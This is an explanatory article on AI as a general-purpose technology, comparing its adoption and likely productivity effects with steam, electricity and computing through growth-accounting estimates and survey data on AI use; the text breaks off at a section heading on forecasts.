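# Comparing AI with steam, electricity and computing as general-purpose technologies

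## How a technology's contribution to growth is measured

Steam power, electricity, and information and communications technology (ICT, meaning computers, software and communications equipment) are the inventions economic historians most often call general-purpose technologies. Each spread through much of the economy and eventually raised productivity, the amount a country produces from a given amount of work and equipment. Many economists think artificial intelligence (AI) is also a general-purpose technology. If it is, the record of the other three is evidence about how soon AI will raise productivity and by how much.

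In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Oxford Review of Economic Policy, 2021), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts used that record to work out, in four steps, what to expect from AI.

1. Steam, electricity and ICT all had large effects on productivity.
2. The effects came after a delay. Steam did next to nothing for British productivity growth before 1830, and electricity's big push in the United States came about 40 years after Thomas Edison began distributing power in New York in 1882.
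3. The delay was shorter for ICT.
4. AI is probably a technology of the same kind, so a delay is likely here too, though a shorter one than for steam or electricity. It may also make research itself more productive, which would matter more in the long run.

In *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), the University of Sussex's announcement of the paper, Crafts called it "highly likely" that people would come to see AI as a classic general-purpose technology. The paper's abstract describes AI only as "potentially" one. Both date from September 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, drew much the same conclusion from Crafts's work, writing that if ICT is any guide, AI will bring benefits sooner than the older technologies did, though perhaps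 without the spectacular growth that enthusiasts predict.

### What counts as a general-purpose technology

The usual definition of a general-purpose technology comes from a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Such a technology spreads to most sectors of the economy. It keeps improving, so its users' costs keep falling, and it makes new products and processes easier to invent in the industries that use it. In Kishtainy's example, a better bread oven doesn't qualify because it only makes bakers more effective.

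The category matters because it affects how long a technology raises productivity growth. An ordinary invention raises growth while firms are adopting it, and the effect fades once everyone who wants it has it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, point out that a general-purpose technology can keep restarting this cycle, because the core technology improves, users invent new things to do with it, and another round of adoption begins. They applied the three criteria to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, and found "suggestive evidence" that it meets them. Their main doubt was whether businesses would reorganise themselves enough for generative AI to become a true general-purpose technology.

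A technology can pass all three tests in this definition and still add almost nothing to growth for decades, as steam did. The first three steps of Crafts's argument therefore also need a way to measure how much a technology adds to growth.

### Splitting up productivity growth

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because each hour of work has more capital behind it, such as machines, buildings or software. Economists call this capital deepening. It can also rise because the same labour and capital together turn out more than before, and the measure of that is total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of labour and capital combined. Growth accounting is the method that divides the growth of labour productivity between these sources. In its simplest form:

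$$g_{Y/L} = \alpha \, g_{K/L} + g_A$$

Here $g$ is a growth rate, $Y$ is output, $L$ is hours worked, $K$ is capital and $A$ is TFP. The weight $\alpha$ is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Using this share as the weight assumes that firms pay for capital and labour what each adds to output at the margin. Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, consider one-third a good approximation of $\alpha$ for long-run comparisons. With that value, 3% annual growth in capital per hour worked adds 1 percentage point to annual labour productivity growth.

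Economists cannot observe TFP directly, so they measure output, hours and capital, and calculate TFP growth as the part of output growth that hours and capital do not explain. Fuller versions of the equation also separate out "labour quality", the contribution of a better educated and more experienced workforce. American labour productivity, for example, grew 2.27% a year between 1989 and 2000. Crafts and Woltjer report that capital deepening contributed 0.96 percentage points of this and labour quality 0.34, which leaves 0.97 for TFP. The split can differ greatly between periods. From 1929 to 1941 labour productivity grew slightly faster, at 2.48% a year, but capital deepening contributed only 0.15 points.

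TFP is an imperfect measure of technology. The remainder also includes economies of scale, better allocation of workers and capital between firms, and measurement errors. It leaves out some technology, because new technology often arrives inside new equipment. A mill owner could not get the benefit of steam power without buying a steam engine, and the simple equation counts that engine as capital deepening, along with every extra warehouse and cart.

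So anyone who wants to know what one technology contributed has to take its equipment out of the general pile of capital and count it separately. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel did this for American ICT in 2000, and Crafts carried the approach back to steam and electricity. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, added a term for spillovers, which makes the contribution of a technology:

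$$C = s \, g_K + \gamma \, g_A + \beta \, g_K$$

The first term, which covers use of the technology, is the growth of the technology's capital, $g_K$, times the share of national income that this capital earns, $s$. The middle term, which covers production, is TFP growth in the industry that makes the equipment, $g_A$, times that industry's output as a share of the economy's, $\gamma$. If computer makers learn to build the same machine with half the labour, the middle term includes that gain.

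The last term covers spillovers, which are productivity gains among users beyond what they paid for the equipment. If a factory owner buys electric motors at a price that reflects their full value, then learns from a neighbour how to lay out the whole factory better around them, only the gain from the better layout is a spillover, and $\beta$ is its size.

### Steam engines and computers

Put numbers in, and the reason for long delays starts to show. Take only the first term, and compare steam engines in Britain between 1800 and 1830 with computer hardware in the United States between 1996 and 2000, using the figures in Crafts's 2001 paper. (These are contributions to the growth of total output, so the capital is total capital and not capital per hour.)

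The contribution of a technology's capital to growth is the capital's growth rate multiplied by the share of national income it earns. British steam-engine capital grew 5.2% a year but earned only about 0.2% of national income, so it added about 0.01 percentage points a year to growth. American computer hardware grew 35.9% a year and earned 1.8% of income, so it added about 0.65 points.

The computers' contribution was about sixty times as large as that of steam, and their larger share of income explains more of the gap than their faster growth. Hardware's share of income was nine times that of steam engines, and it grew about seven times as fast. If British steam power had grown at the pace of American computers, 35.9% a year, but its share of income had stayed at 0.2%, it would have added about 0.07 percentage points to annual growth, which few people would have noticed.

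The production term widens the gap between steam and computing. Crafts put TFP growth in steam power at zero for 1800 to 1830 because the engines were not getting cheaper, so the term added nothing to growth. In the late 1990s, the American computer industry's TFP grew 14.2% a year. The industry's share of output was 1.6%, so the term added another 0.23 percentage points to annual growth.

The share for steam is an estimate based on patchy records of horsepower and engine costs. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) doubled it to 0.4% and switched to horsepower per worker, which grew 3.9% a year. The resulting contribution is still tiny, at about 0.02 percentage points a year. Further revision seems unlikely to make it large, because Britain had only about 160,000 horsepower of steam in 1830, no more than it got from water.

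The computer figure depends on how statisticians measure prices. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine that costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast counts as more capital. No such price index exists for steam engines. British statisticians did not make the adjustment for computers at the time, and between 1989 and 1994 their figures showed computer prices falling 8.8 percentage points a year more slowly than the American figures did. If the growth of hardware in the example is reduced by the same 8.8 points, hardware still contributes about 0.49 points. The correction is far too small to change the result of the comparison with steam, but one of this size could change the result of a closer comparison, such as ICT with electricity.

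A technology can improve very quickly and still add little to growth as long as its share of the economy is small. Crafts used this point to answer the economist Robert Solow, who said in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Crafts thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much so soon.

Weak productivity figures in AI's early years are therefore poor evidence against it, but they are not evidence for it either, since a technology that never becomes important also starts with a small share. It would be better to track AI's own share and growth rate, but the official American accounts do not make that easy. Redmond (2026) explains in *AI and the rise of software investment* that the Bureau of Labor Statistics captures AI only implicitly, as part of the software that businesses use in production.

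### Compared with what?

Growth accounting measures what Crafts calls a technology's gross contribution, which is the growth that came through its equipment and the industry that made that equipment. It is harder to estimate how much slower growth would have been without the technology, because people would have used the money they spent on it for something else.

Economic historians also approach that question by estimating the social saving, which is the extra cost of doing the same job with the next best technology. For railways, this is how much more it would have cost to send the same traffic by canal. Robert Fogel made the method famous with a 1964 study of American railroads, which concluded that no single innovation was vital to the country's growth in the nineteenth century. The figures for Britain are also modest. G. R. Hawke put the social saving of railways in England and Wales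 in 1850 at £9.7 million, a little under 2% of Britain's GDP of £523 million.

Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, showed how the two methods differ. Growth accounting assumes that without railways, the economy would have had less capital, by the full value of the railways. The social saving assumes that investors would have put the same money into something else and earned the same return, so it counts only the TFP term and not the capital-deepening term. For British railways between 1830 and 1860, the capital-deepening term is 0.15 percentage points a year and the TFP term is 0.05. The railways' contribution is therefore 0.20 points under growth accounting and 0.05 under the social saving.

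Neither extreme assumption is very believable. Investors who could not build railways would have found other projects, but probably worse ones, at least at that scale. Crafts guessed that many economists would put the truth in between, and gave both figures as benchmarks. A better estimate would require a model of how much other investment the new technology displaced and how much it encouraged, and Crafts's 2003 paper on steam does not include one.

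Likewise, if an economist found that AI contributed half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, productivity would not necessarily be growing half a point faster than before. Baily and colleagues note that machine learning and other digital technology already contribute to the recent trend, and that their effect may be waning. Generative AI would have to replace that contribution just to keep productivity growth where it is.

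### The trouble with spillovers

The other weakness is the last term of the equation, spillovers. Crafts and Woltjer state that there is no generally agreed method for measuring them. National figures include these gains in the TFP of the industries that use the technology, but economists lack a reliable way to tell how much of that TFP to credit to the technology and how much to better management, more competition or anything else that happened at the same time.

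For steam, Crafts settled for an upper limit on the spillover. He used cotton, the industry where steam should have helped most. Cotton's total factor productivity (TFP) grew about 2% a year between 1830 and 1860, and its output was about a tenth of GDP. Crediting all of that growth to steam gives a spillover of 0.2 percentage points a year, which is surely too high.

The evidence is best for electricity. Paul David and Gavin Wright compared American manufacturing industries of the 1920s and found that TFP had accelerated more in those that had gone further in fitting machines with their own electric motors. Their results imply that the motors added 2.4 percentage points a year to TFP growth in manufacturing. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so Crafts in 2001 put the spillover for the whole economy at 0.7 points a year, assuming none in the other 70%. This spillover makes up most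 of electricity's measured contribution in the 1920s. Twenty years later, Crafts and Woltjer also followed David's approach but put the spillover at only about 0.2 points.

Spillovers from ICT were even harder to measure. A study of American industries from 1974 to 1991 could not rule out that computers had no effect on TFP in the industries that bought them. TFP growth outside the ICT-producing industries then roughly doubled in the late 1990s, from 0.51 to 1.13 points a year. Most economists thought ICT spillovers were partly responsible, but when Crafts wrote in 2001 nobody had measured how much they contributed. Even Crafts and Woltjer's 2021 comparison of the three technologies includes a spillover estimate only for electricity in the 1920s.

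## What steam, electricity and ICT added, and when

Crafts and Woltjer measured steam in Britain, and electricity and ICT in the United States, because each country was the leading economy when those technologies arrived. Their estimates below are in percentage points of labour productivity growth a year. The TFP column covers only the production of the technology, except in the row that adds spillovers.

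| Technology | Period | Total | Capital deepening | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1760–1830 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| | 1830–1870 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Electricity (US) | 1899–1919 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| | 1919–1929, without spillovers | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 1919–1929, with spillovers | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| | 1929–1941 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
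| ICT (US) | 1974–1995 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

The wait between invention and economic impact got shorter with each technology. Steam added almost nothing before 1830, and Crafts and Woltjer date its greatest impact to the third quarter of the nineteenth century, nearly 100 years after James Watt's patent. Electricity had its greatest impact in the 1920s. ICT added an average of 0.77 points a year from 1974, only 15 years after the microchip appeared. If counted from the first electronic computers in the 1940s, ICT's wait was about 30 years, still shorter than electricity's.

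These small annual contributions compound. Steam's add up to a rise of about 28% in British output per hour between 1830 and 1910. ICT's add up to a rise of about 41% between 1974 and 2012, in less than half the time steam took. Electricity's add up to only about 8% between 1899 and 1941, even with spillovers included.

### Steam: costly engines and few users

Early steam engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. Engineers did not understand the science well, and they made little progress between 1800 and about 1840. Water power was cheaper for most users. Even in textiles, which later became the biggest user of steam, water stayed cheaper in most of the industry until the 1830s.

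Steam spread slowly. Crafts put Britain's total steam power at about 35,000 horsepower in 1800 and 1.7 million in 1870, when steam engines were still only about 2.5% of the country's capital stock. Textile mills, ironworks and coal mines used steam heavily, while farming and most services outside transport hardly used it. The historian G. N. von Tunzelmann estimated that if Watt had never improved the steam engine, British national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1% lower.

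After 1840 engineers began converting engines to high pressure, and by the mid-1850s the price of steam power had roughly halved. But steam's contribution to growth jumped mainly because of railways. In Crafts's 2002 estimates, steam added 0.24 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1830 and 1860. Railways account for 0.20 of that, and stationary engines, which drove mills and pumped out mines, for only 0.04. Steam therefore took a long time to raise productivity growth much, partly because railways came later than stationary engines.

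### Electricity: rebuilding the factory

The buildings that firms put electricity into held it back more than the technology itself did. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried its power to the machines, which had to stand where the belts could reach them. A factory owner who replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts gained little.

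The big gains came from "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) summarises the advantages that the historian Warren Devine identified in 1983. Firms could arrange machines to suit the work, rearrange them later and move materials more easily. They could also build single-storey factories with lighter frames, because the building no longer had to support heavy shafts. All of this saved capital, but much of it required a new factory.

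American firms made the change on a large scale in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's power station opened. The horsepower of these motors in manufacturing grew 6.2% a year between 1919 and 1929. Older estimates by the economist John Kendrick show TFP growth in manufacturing rising from 0.5% a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3% a year in the 1920s. The timing is consistent with electricity contributing to that acceleration, though it was not responsible for all of it. In the 1930s the growth of motor horsepower slowed to 2.9% a year, and Bakker and colleagues could no longer detect a spillover from it.

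### ICT and the Solow paradox

The economic historian Paul David made this story famous around 1990 by comparing the computer with the dynamo, which generates electricity. Solow had complained that computers were not showing up in the productivity statistics, and David's comparison offered a possible explanation, that firms had not yet reorganised around them. In Kishtainy's account, firms this time had to reshape their administration.

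The great advantage of computers over steam engines and electric motors was price. American computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell 22.2% a year between 1974 and 1995. At that rate, the cost of a given amount of computing halves in less than three years. The cost of steam power did not halve until the mid-1850s.

Crafts was unimpressed by Solow's productivity paradox because, when Solow described it in 1987, ICT was already adding more than twice as much to annual productivity growth as steam ever had. Crafts and Woltjer call this contribution "already stunning" by earlier standards.

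Solow was still right about total productivity growth, which was very weak despite ICT's large contribution. American TFP growth fell from 2.21% a year in 1960–73 to 0.48% in 1973–89. Most early studies also understated ICT's contribution because they counted computers but left out software and communications equipment. Crafts calculated in 2001 that this narrower definition cuts ICT's contribution to output growth in 1974–90 from 0.69 percentage points a year to 0.46.

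Crafts conceded in 2001 that there was still little evidence of spillovers from computers. That is a large concession, since spillovers make up most of electricity's contribution in its best decade.

ICT contributed the most to productivity growth between 1995 and 2004, after Solow's remark. In 2004–12, its contribution was less than half as large.

### Why the electricity estimates shrank

Electricity looked far more important in Crafts's 2001 paper, at 0.56 points a year for 1899–1929 and 0.98 for 1919–29. On those figures, electricity in the 1920s was ahead of anything ICT achieved before 1995. Breaking both estimates for 1919–29 into parts makes it easier to see what changed:

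| Electricity, 1919–29 | Crafts (2001) | Crafts and Woltjer (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| TFP in production | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Spillovers | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Total | 0.98 | 0.37 |

About three-quarters of the fall comes from spillovers. The 2001 figure relied on David and Wright's comparison of manufacturing industries. Bakker and colleagues ran a similar comparison with more industries and new TFP estimates, and found a spillover of only 0.16 points for the whole economy. Their estimate of overall TFP growth was also lower, at 1.3% a year for 1899–1941 against Kendrick's 1.7%. Kendrick had missed much of the improvement in workers' education, so his TFP figures included gains that came from better schooling.

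Electricity's direct TFP contribution of 0.07 points and its spillover of 0.16 add up to 0.23, the TFP total that Bakker and colleagues report. Crafts and Woltjer's TFP total is 0.30. The 0.07 difference equals the direct contribution, so their table may count that contribution twice, or it may use a later, larger estimate of the spillover. If it is double counted, electricity's overall contribution in the 1920s was 0.30 points, not 0.37.

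The rest of the fall is in capital, probably because the estimates differ in coverage. In 2001 Crafts included the power companies' own plant, which supplied 0.18 of the 0.23 points. Without it, the old figure is 0.05, close to the new one. The 2001 paper also measured contributions to total output rather than output per hour, but that matters little. When Crafts switched to output per hour in 2002, the estimate for 1899–1929 only fell from 0.56 to 0.54. Crafts pointed out another upward bias in the estimate for those three decades. The earliest data on electrical equipment's share of the capital stock were for 1925, and the share must have been smaller in 1899.

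Electricity's rank therefore depends mostly on spillovers, the component economists are worst at measuring. The new estimate is better than the old one, but it is still a correlation across a few dozen industries at most, and Bakker and colleagues urge caution about it.

ICT's figures rest on quality-adjusted computer prices, and in 2001 Crafts had no equivalent for steam engines or electric motors. To see how much this favours ICT, he recalculated its contribution using the slower price falls in the British statistics. This takes a little under 0.1 percentage points off the capital contribution and about the same off TFP, which would bring ICT's contribution before 1995 down to roughly 0.5 or 0.6 points a year. That is about equal to the 2001 figure for electricity in 1899–1929, but still above the revised one. Crafts and Woltjer also think quality-adjusted prices for electric motors would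 be unlikely to close the gap, since motor prices never fell the way computer prices did.

### No single technology dominated

Electricity accounted for only a small part of American productivity growth even in its best decade, 1919 to 1929. It contributed 0.37 points a year, of which 0.07 came from capital deepening and 0.30 from TFP. That 0.30 was about 18% of total TFP growth of 1.63% a year, or 14% using Bakker and colleagues' lower estimate. Steam's share was similar in Britain in the middle of the nineteenth century, when it contributed 0.12 points a year to total TFP growth of around 0.7 points.

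Bakker and colleagues also tested a broader claim by the economist Robert Gordon, who attributed America's fast growth in this era to a few "great inventions": electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and the new communications and entertainment industries. Together, the sectors built on these inventions produced about 38% of TFP growth between 1899 and 1941. The three sectors that contributed most were wholesale and retail trade, railroads and farming. Trade ranked only 24th of 38 sectors by rate of TFP growth, but it was so large that a modest improvement there added more to total growth than a rapid one in a small industry.

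ICT comes closest to being an exception. The industries producing it accounted for about 54% of American TFP growth between 1974 and 2012, or 0.43 of the 0.79 percentage points a year. That share is so large partly because TFP grew slowly in the rest of the economy. It rose less than 0.4% a year outside ICT production over this period, compared with about 1.3% a year outside electricity in the 1920s.

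Productivity growth also depended on more than access to the technology. British firms could buy electric motors too, yet TFP in British electrical engineering grew 2.0% a year between the wars, against 5.0% in the American industry. Bakker and colleagues credit America's lead to an educated workforce, heavy spending on research, and competition that forced weak firms to improve or close. In the University of Sussex announcement, Crafts similarly warned that optimism about AI was no reason to neglect other reforms, such as dealing with weaker competition.

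### Wages in the First Industrial Revolution

Productivity can rise without raising pay. The economic historian Robert Allen found that in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, British output per worker rose while real wages stagnated. Wages rose in line with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Allen called the period of stagnation "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers at the time.

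Crafts thought wages grew slowly mainly because there was so little productivity growth to share. ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, reported figures from a draft of his work showing that real wages rose 12% and GDP per worker rose 16% between 1770 and 1820. Even if wages had kept pace with GDP per worker, they would have grown only about 0.3% a year.

In the published version of *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2022) agreed that GDP per worker grew faster than the purchasing power of wages, but found that labour's share of national income changed little. The two findings are compatible because they use different prices. If cloth gets cheaper and bread does not, a mill owner can pay out the same share of revenue in wages, but the workers' pay will buy less bread than the growth in their output would suggest.

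The wage data are also in some doubt. Historians usually estimate yearly incomes from daily wages, without knowing how many days people worked. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, in *Unreal wages?*, used payments to workers hired by the year and concluded that the usual method underestimates labour incomes during the Industrial Revolution. Population was also growing fast, which in earlier centuries would have lowered living standards, so Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, suggested that slow wage growth might count as a good outcome.

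Crafts's explanation works best for the years before 1830. The 12% and 16% figures stop in 1820, but Allen's pause continues for another generation. Labour productivity grew 1.1% a year between 1830 and 1860, so if wages were still stagnating in the 1830s and 1840s, slow productivity growth cannot be the only reason.

Crafts also rejected technological unemployment as the cause, partly because steam had so little effect until the end of the period. That argument doesn't rule out the effects of other machinery, since inventors developed the famous textile machines for other sources of power. Those machines affected workers differently depending on their jobs. When the spinning jenny made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, demand for weavers rose, and so did their wages. Then the power loom mechanised weaving, and Engels found hand-loom weavers working 18 hours a day for collapsing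 pay. Pay in one trade can collapse even while the national average rises slowly, as Crafts found it did.

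## Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies

Steam and electricity raised productivity late partly because they spread slowly. AI seems to be spreading much faster, which would be a good reason to expect its productivity gains to come sooner. Whether it is faster depends on what "adoption" means. Economists use the word to mean the share of people who have used a technology, the share of firms that use it, or sometimes how much of their work people do with it.

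How many people and companies use AI can differ greatly from how intensively they use it. A large company counts as one AI user whether one employee drafts an advertisement with a chatbot or every employee uses AI all day. Intensity matters most for productivity, since a tool can only speed up the work that people do with it. So a million people who each try a free chatbot once barely affect a country's output.

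*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) traces how 25 major technologies spread across the world over two centuries. Poor countries gradually caught up in how soon new technologies reached them, but they fell further behind in how much they used them. In the paper's model, these two trends account for most of the change in the world distribution of income over the period.

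### How many people use AI

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compared AI with the PC and the internet by reusing old survey questions. In 1984 the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate, began asking workers whether they directly used a computer for their jobs. In 2024 Bick and colleagues asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They kept the old order of questions and swapped in the new technology, Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024). More than 10,000 adults aged 18 to 64 answered online in August and November 2024, and the economists weighted the answers to match the working-age population.

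The version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* published in *Management Science* in 2026 reports that 45% of these adults used generative AI in late 2024. Among workers, 27% had used it for work in the previous week, with 10% using it every workday and 17% on only some days.

Bick and colleagues compared technologies at the same age, counting from the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in 2022. Three years after the IBM PC, 25% of workers used a computer at work. Two years after ChatGPT, between 31% and 33% used generative AI at work, according to their quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. In a February 2025 draft of their paper, they gave a lower figure, 26.5%, and concluded only that AI had spread at work as fast as the PC. In the published version, they concluded that it had spread faster.

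AI's lead was much bigger outside work. According to the draft, 34% of adults used generative AI outside their jobs, compared with 5% who used a computer at home in 1984. The internet took two years to reach 20% of people and seven to reach 60%.

The 1984 question covered any computer, so the 25% probably includes workers using older office machines unrelated to the IBM PC, which makes the PC's spread look faster than it was. Outside work, the comparison favors AI, because the newer question also counted people who used AI away from home, for example on a phone. Online surveys may also attract people who like technology, but Bick and colleagues point out that a Pew survey of postal addresses, which included people without internet access, found a similar level of ChatGPT use.

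Use of generative AI has grown since. By the second quarter of 2026, 45% of workers used it for their jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monitor *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, last updated in November, reports that 62% of US adults used it for any purpose in May 2026. Only about a quarter of users use it every day, and one of the monitor's three surveys of workplace use shows a recent fall.

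### How many firms use AI, and how much

The official figures for firms are much lower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that the share had reached 24% by October. Earlier figures are not comparable, because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026).

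Other sources give far higher numbers. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. Its data come from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, whose customers may be quicker than most to try new technology. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of executives which implies that 78% of the American labour force worked at firms using AI in November 2025.

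Part of the gap comes from firm size. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ 56% of workers. Large firms use AI more, so a figure that counts workers is higher than one that counts firms. Allen thought this probably explained a considerable share of the difference, but it can't explain most of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, shows that weighting the official survey by employment raises the share using AI only from 18% to 32%. The rest of the gap may depend on what people count as using AI. Allen suggests that firms answering the official survey may report only substantial use, while executives may feel pressure to report some use.

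Whichever figure is right, most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms were "not using AI very intensively or at all". In the Census study, 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives in four countries, who used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

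The share of working hours in which people use AI is probably the most useful measure for productivity. It rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on the same survey as Bick and colleagues. Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who had used AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough idea of use per user: AI assisted about 15% of a weekly user's hours at the start and 16% at the end. So most of the growth came from new users. (Earlier users may still have deepened their use, if the newcomers were lighter users who pulled down the average.)

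Hours of use could understate how heavily people use AI, because people can hand whole tasks to it. Someone who spends five minutes giving an AI agent a programming job, then leaves it running all afternoon, may report only the five minutes. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, instead looks at tokens, the fragments of words that AI models read and write. It estimates that tokens per user of OpenAI's products rose as much as 20-fold between late 2023 and late 2024, though some of the increase may just reflect longer answers.

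### The longer record

New technologies were spreading increasingly fast long before AI. Epoch AI estimated that the time a technology took to reach 70% of US households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. The estimate covers only technologies that eventually reached 70%, and most of them were consumer electronics.

If the trend had continued to 2022, ChatGPT would have needed about 8 years to reach 10% of households and 12 years to reach half. Epoch AI estimates that 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT every week within two years, and 30% about six months after that. The comparison is inexact because the trend is for households and the ChatGPT figures are for individuals, but that difference can hardly explain such a large gap.

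In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to go from invention to adoption in 166 countries. This lag averaged 45 years and was shorter for newer technologies. In a 2008 draft, they noted that adoption had been speeding up throughout the two centuries covered by their data, so computers cannot have started the trend.

In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies and found average lags of 49 years for electricity, 14 for PCs and 6 for the internet. These averages include poor countries, so they aren't directly comparable with American figures for AI. Some recent technologies have also spread slowly. The average lag was 37 years for electric cars and 56 for solar power, both of which need a lot of new equipment.

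### Why AI can spread quickly

AI's users already had most of the equipment they needed. PCs were expensive in 1984, and the internet required a modem and a subscription, but people can try ChatGPT for free on a phone or laptop they already own. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, also credit AI's ease of use, since people can type or speak to it without special training. They contrast this with electricity, which took more than 30 years to reach American farms after it reached the cities. AI does need a great deal of new equipment, but it is in data centres, so users don't have to buy or install it.

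Improvements can spread over the same networks. A mill owner who wanted high-pressure steam had to convert the engine or buy another, while an AI company can offer a new model to all its customers at once. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many AI models, moved to the newest model within two months.

The low cost also makes adoption weaker evidence that a technology is valuable. A firm that bought PCs in 1984 must have expected a lot from them, but a firm can try a chatbot for free. Bick and colleagues therefore warn that similar adoption rates for AI and PCs do not imply similar benefits. Existing devices and networks give firms access to AI, but firms may still need to reorganise their data and their work, much as factory owners had to rebuild around electric motors. Appel and colleagues think this could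 hold back AI's more complex uses.

### Choosing a starting date

Comparisons at the same age depend on when each technology was born. Bick and colleagues started with the IBM PC in 1981, but three popular PCs had already gone on sale in 1977, and starting there would make the PC's spread look slower. (They chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT.)

Esposito and Zhang, both at the company micro1, deal with this by dividing each technology's history into a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. For AI, the breakthrough is AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The first usable product is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and the mass standard is ChatGPT. Their dates make it possible to work out when electricity and computing were as old as AI is in 2026:

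| AI's clock starts with | AI's age in 2026 | Electricity at that age | Computing at that age |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 (breakthrough) | 14 years | 1896, counting from Edison's power station in 1882 | 1985, counting from the microprocessor in 1971 |
| GPT-2, 2019 (first usable product) | 7 years | 1903, counting from the Niagara transmission line in 1896 | 1984, counting from the first popular PCs in 1977 |
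| ChatGPT, 2022 (mass standard) | 4 years | No date given | 1985, counting from the IBM PC in 1981 |

Measured from the same stage of each technology, AI in 2026 is about as old as computing was in 1984 or 1985. In 1984, 25% of workers used a computer for their jobs, while 45% now use generative AI, so AI has spread faster than computing from any of the three starting points.

Comparisons that mix the stages give very different results. If AI is dated from AlexNet and computing from the IBM PC, 2026 corresponds to 1995, when ICT's best decade for productivity began. If AI is dated from ChatGPT and computing from the microprocessor, 2026 corresponds to 1975, 20 years before that decade. The choice of starting points matters less for electricity, because even the most favourable mix, AlexNet with Niagara, only matches 2026 to 1910, well before electricity's boom in the 1920s.

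The comparison with the internet depends even more on the choice of starting point. Esposito and Zhang match GPT-2 with the commercial internet of 1995, which makes 2026 equivalent to 2002. About 42% of workers used the internet then, so AI is barely ahead. If the starting point is ChatGPT, as it was for Bick and colleagues, 2026 is equivalent to 1999. The share of workers using the internet was 16% in 1997 and 26% in 2000, so AI is far ahead. ChatGPT seems the better match, since few people could do useful work with GPT-2. Epoch AI also considers it unreasonable to start with language models from before about 2020, because they were so much less useful than today's.

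AI's lead is least clear in how intensively people use it. Esposito and Zhang compare the 24% of businesses using AI with the tenth of factory power that electric motors supplied eight years after the Niagara line opened. A share of factory power measures intensity, so a closer counterpart is the 6.3% of working hours in which people use AI. AI took about seven years to reach that share counting from GPT-2, which is no faster than electric motors, or three and a half years counting from ChatGPT.

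## How much AI may add to growth

Fast adoption can bring AI's productivity gains forward, but it doesn't settle how large they will be. Economists have mostly forecast their size by assuming that AI will repeat an earlier boom, or by adding up the tasks that AI could make cheaper. The forecasts range from less than 0.1 to more than 1 percentage point of extra growth a year.

### Forecasting from earlier booms

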